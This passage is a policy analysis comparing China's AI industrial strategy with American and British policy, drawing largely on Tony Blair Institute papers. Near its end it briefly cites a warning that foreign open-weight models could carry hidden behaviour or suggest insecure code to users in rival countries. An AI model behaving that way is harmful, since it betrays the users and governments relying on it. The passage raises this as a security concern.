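Beijing will accept some failed firms and duplicated factories in electric vehicles and green energy, because China may need the capacity later and wants companies that can compete worldwide. It is also willing to tolerate more waste in strategically important new technologies. The institute sees little reason to keep spare capacity in cement and steel, which depend on a struggling property sector. However, it is hard for local officials to tell which waste is useful. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, even though these are strategic industries and the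 institute itself gives electric vehicles as an example of where waste can be worthwhile.

The American Affairs essay is more positive about competition. It says that provinces test policies that others then copy, and that they specialise in different roles because their land, power and skills differ. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with no leading AI developers, has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate, and now has more than fifty data centres. The essay claims that Beijing didn't tell such provinces what to specialise in. But it also says that a national programme from 2022, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", forces western provinces, including Guizhou, to specialise by sending them computing work from the coast. Guizhou is therefore weak evidence that provinces would specialise without central direction.

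The essay also gives reasons to expect more duplication. Provinces usually have to put in their own money to get money from the national AI fund, so each has a stake in the same industry. They can also outbid one another with vouchers. Hangzhou has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million, while the usual range is $140,000 to $200,000. This supports the institute's view that Beijing has to change local incentives, because some of Beijing's own policies encourage the competition it wants to reduce.

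### Could weak demand defeat the strategy?

Guo and Xu (2026), two researchers at Stanford, argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that an industrial revolution needs buyers as well as inventions. High wages and incomes in the United States make automation worth paying for. In China, they say, state control of resources holds down household income, so demand is weak, factories produce too much and prices keep falling. Better coordination between provinces wouldn't solve this problem. Neither would AI, which could make the surplus worse if it only helps factories produce more.

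They see a similar problem in AI services. In 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Ernie Bot, Qwen and DeepSeek each had between 10 million and 150 million monthly users, many of whom paid little or nothing. With fewer users, Chinese developers have less revenue and less data for improving their models, which weakens the feedback loop that the institute hopes wide adoption could create.

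Guo and Xu are persuasive about demand at home. Beijing has tried and failed for more than a decade to raise household consumption, and many Chinese companies find that AI returns less than they expected. Their claim that China cannot lead is harder to defend. It rests partly on past industrial revolutions having all begun in advanced capitalist democracies, but there have been too few such revolutions to establish a rule. Chinese companies can also sell abroad. The institute notes that exports grew by 5.5 per cent in 2025 even though sales to the United States fell by a fifth. Foreign demand has limits too, as Vietnam, Brazil and Russia have already put up barriers to cheap Chinese goods. An ageing workforce also gives factories a reason to automate even when sales are weak. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to reduce the profits from AI than to stop companies using it.

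### Training, attracting and promoting talent

The Central Committee's 2025 Recommendations make scientific and technical talent a national strategic priority in its own right. The institute expects this to mean compulsory AI education from primary school, more university places in strategic subjects, and large retraining programmes for workers. Children who start school during this Plan will still be in school when it ends in 2030, so retraining and recruitment matter more for now.

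Recruitment is difficult because many of China's best researchers live abroad. The institute says an overwhelming majority of top Chinese-born AI researchers who studied in the United States have stayed there. Guo and Xu write that major international AI awards almost never go to work done at Chinese institutions, though prizes tend to come years after the research and may not reflect recent progress. Beijing wants to bring Chinese researchers home and attract foreigners, and the Recommendations call for an immigration system for highly skilled workers.

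The leadership also wants its officials to have more technical knowledge. Under Mao, the Party debated whether officials should be "red" (politically loyal) or "expert", and the institute says the Party now wants both. Beijing increasingly moves managers from aerospace and advanced manufacturing into senior political posts, partly because they have few local ties that might compete with loyalty to the centre. More than a third of the 205 full members first appointed to the current Central Committee had technical backgrounds, an increase of 35 per cent on the previous committee.

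The institute also looked at ten rising officials born after 1970 who were already deputy Party secretaries. Nine had a background in STEM or finance, and eight had worked in state-owned companies. The sample is small, and including finance makes the technical share look larger. Experience in state companies may also be of limited use in regulating private AI developers such as DeepSeek.

Officials also face rising political demands. Political commitment is to be the main criterion for appointments, and the Recommendations say officials should face demotion as well as promotion. The institute cites an estimate that 14 per cent of Party and government officials may have been punished in some way in 2025, which would be a record. It thinks stricter discipline will help the leadership carry out the Plan. Stricter discipline could also make officials less willing to try unproven technology or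 admit that a favoured local AI project has failed.

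## How does China's approach compare with those of the United States and Britain?

In its February paper, the Tony Blair Institute accepts that American companies may stay ahead in frontier models, but thinks China can compete through scale, state capacity and energy infrastructure, which all help a country put AI into ordinary factories and services. The paper does not measure these strengths. According to the institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Serving a model to millions of users takes chips and electricity, just as training one does. China's advantage in scale therefore lies in its factories and customers, but its shortage of chips limits how much AI it can supply to them.

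The institute doesn't always contrast China and the United States so sharply. In a press release about AI in poorer countries, published a day before the China paper, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) wrote that "the US and China race at the frontier".

### American policy on adoption and open models

Much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't fit the institute's picture of American policy, although its title, *Winning the Race*, does. The administration argued that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, was holding AI back more than a lack of models. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies could quickly test AI tools with regulators' support. It also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications.

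The Action Plan backed open-weight models too. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), this was a pivot, because the Biden administration had combined export controls with a strategy built around closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. The China paper came out nine days after *Open Source* but doesn't mention the change.

China and the United States both want the best models and wide use of them, and they differ more in method than in aims. Beijing publishes targets for AI devices and agents and expects ministries and provinces to pursue them. Washington relies mostly on companies and tries to remove obstacles to adoption.

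Washington has also intervened more directly in who may use American AI. In mid-2026 it temporarily restricted access to two new American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The White House seems to have made that decision alone, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Access to American chips can also come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on its work with China in return for advanced American computing power.

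### How far Chinese models trail American ones

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI models, every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

By contrast, Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The findings differ partly because Stanford compares scores and Epoch compares dates, and a small lead in scores can take months to make up. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, while Epoch never ranks a Chinese model first, so they must be scoring the models differently.

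In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This figure covers open-weight models from every country, but Chinese companies lead in developing them, so it is a rough guide to China's position.

In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model so far. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that it came third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. American companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

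Using a model a few months behind the newest matters little to a factory that wants to inspect parts or schedule deliveries, but it matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newest one.

### Selling Chinese AI abroad

The institute suggests that China could shape AI worldwide without having the best models, by selling affordable ones together with cloud services, 5G networks and robots. A government that buys such a bundle trains its staff on Chinese systems and builds public services around them. Over time, switching becomes more expensive and Chinese technical standards spread further. *Open Source* calls this "vertical lock-in". It also describes "horizontal lock-in", in which developers build so many applications around one family of models that they find it hard to leave, whoever supplies the hardware.

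The institute's clearest example is Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. This marketing shows that Huawei offers the bundle, but not how many customers have bought it or whether they feel locked in.

There is better evidence that people use Chinese models on their own. The institute reported in February 2026 that Chinese models made up around 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption in recent months, against 25 to 30 per cent for American ones. These worldwide shares include users in China. Downloads from Hugging Face are probably a better sign of foreign interest because China blocks the site, though some Chinese developers get round the block. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the site, and Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama. Developers also now base more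 of their new adapted versions on Qwen than on any other family, which is stronger evidence of use than downloads because adapting a model takes work.

But companies that adopt China's open-weight models don't necessarily adopt its chips and data centres too. A company in Nairobi or São Paulo can download Qwen and run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre. Huawei also can't make enough AI chips for China, so it will struggle to export many. For now, China is more likely to spread its models and software than a complete alternative to American AI.

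### Pressure on emerging economies

Countries that might buy Chinese AI also have to compete with Chinese factories that use it. The Tony Blair Institute notes that Beijing's plan to keep making cheap goods breaks with the "flying geese" pattern of development, in which richer countries leave such work to poorer ones. Commodity exporters would gain from Chinese demand, but countries that depend on manufacturing would struggle to match China's scale, supply chains and automation, and the institute expects this to strain their ties with Beijing.

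The institute points to trade barriers in Vietnam, Brazil and Russia as early signs. Vietnam put temporary duties on galvanised steel from China and South Korea, and Russia's barriers were on cars. These disputes show that cheap Chinese exports already cause resentment, but not that AI is the cause. The institute's warning about AI is a forecast that depends on whether Chinese manufacturers can use AI to lower their prices.

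Beijing promises developing countries "South-South cooperation", but the institute thinks Beijing will find this increasingly hard to reconcile with an industrial programme it considers existential. Brazil, which has both tariffs on Chinese goods and a joint AI laboratory with China, shows that trade disputes needn't end cooperation on AI.

### Britain's policy

The institute doesn't compare China with Britain in the February paper. British policy has changed a good deal since then, partly because ministers worry about relying on American technology.

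*A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out the £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that Keir Starmer's government published in June 2026. About two-thirds of the money is for a national supercomputer, due in 2030. The plan also includes £120 million to help British companies design and test new chips. Ministers promised to spend £150 million on new chips for running AI models if the chips meet specifications agreed in advance. A start-up can then raise money knowing it has a likely customer.

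China and Britain are both creating demand for domestic chips. China is holding up imports from Nvidia, while Britain is promising to buy domestic chips itself. The latest phase of China's national chip fund is roughly thirty times the size of Britain's whole hardware plan. Britain is concentrating on chip design, where it has strong companies such as Arm, while China is trying to manufacture advanced chips as well.

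Starmer resigned later in June, and his successor, Andy Burnham, has kept much the same approach. In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, so even this security project will run largely on American AI.

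In November the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Later that month, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Critics want a clearer plan from Britain. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July a committee of MPs found "no coherent strategic framework" behind the country's science and technology partnerships, though the committee didn't want Britain to build every part of an AI system itself. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports that in October the council, which advises the prime minister, warned that Britain could become merely a high-value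 customer for AI.

Public opinion is another obstacle to adoption. In a Tony Blair Institute poll of more than 3,700 British adults, 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*.

| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Higher productivity and self-reliance | The leading models, and worldwide use of American AI | Growth, security and less reliance on foreign technology |
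| State's role | Sets targets, funds industries and steers provinces | Leaves most development to companies but controls exports | Invests in companies, buys early products and tests models |
| Chips | Subsidises design and manufacturing, but trails by about four years | Has the market leader, Nvidia, and restricts sales to China | Supports chip design and promises to buy new chips |
| Open models | Its companies lead the field | Government has backed them since 2025, but the best American models are closed | Ministers want to attract open-source developers |
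| Adoption | Targets for AI devices and agents in 2027 and 2030 | Removes obstacles for companies | Promotes AI in firms and public services, but many people distrust it |

### The institute's advice for Britain

The Tony Blair Institute published its main advice on reliance on foreign AI, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, in January 2026. Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Keegan McBride, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander wrote it, according to the institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026). Osman is not a co-author. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country keeps its sovereignty by having real choices, and that trying to build everything at home is too slow and expensive for most countries.

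They suggest that a government choose between three approaches for each part of an AI system, from energy and chips to models and applications:

- **Control** means owning a system or having legal or operational command of it, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw it.
- **Steer** means influencing systems that others own, through regulation, government purchasing and technical standards.
- **Depend** means relying on foreign suppliers, preferably on terms that the government has negotiated and with some transfer of skills.

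The authors apply this to six countries, but not to Britain. Applied to Britain, it might mean controlling the computing power behind health care and defence, steering through the AI Security Institute, and depending on American companies for frontier models.

*Open Source*, whose lead author is Guy Ward-Jackson, develops the case for adapting existing models. In a later commentary, *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national Open-Source AI Lab that would grow out of the government's AI incubator, i.AI. The lab would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, build tools that government departments can share, and help maintain the open software that AI systems rely on.

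This advice and the China paper share the idea that countries gain most from AI by using it widely. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. But the institute recommends deployment to Britain because Britain can't afford to compete at the frontier, whereas China is paying for frontier research, chips and deployment together, partly for self-reliance. China also has its own models to deploy and a vast manufacturing sector to use them. Even if its strategy succeeds, that won't prove that Britain can do well with foreign models and far fewer factories.

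The advice is weakest on how Britain would secure those foreign models. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* recommends multi-year agreements with frontier AI companies that include stable prices and a promise not to interrupt service. A company can't keep that promise if its own government forbids the service, and within months the US government showed that it was willing to restrict access. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes British firms losing overnight a model they had started building on. Anthropic objected that it had received little detail and had seen no evidence of a serious flaw.

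The authors recommend fallbacks, including domestic data centres and open-weight models. But a British data centre doesn't help if the model it needs is closed and the developer can no longer supply it. Open-weight models are safer in this respect, because nobody can take them back once a user has downloaded them. However, many of the best are Chinese, and the authors warn that foreign models could contain hidden behaviour or suggest insecure code to users in a rival country. The institute's proposal for the lab doesn't cover whether British departments should build on Chinese models. The lab would be more useful if it tested those models and kept approved alternatives ready before public services came to rely on American ones.
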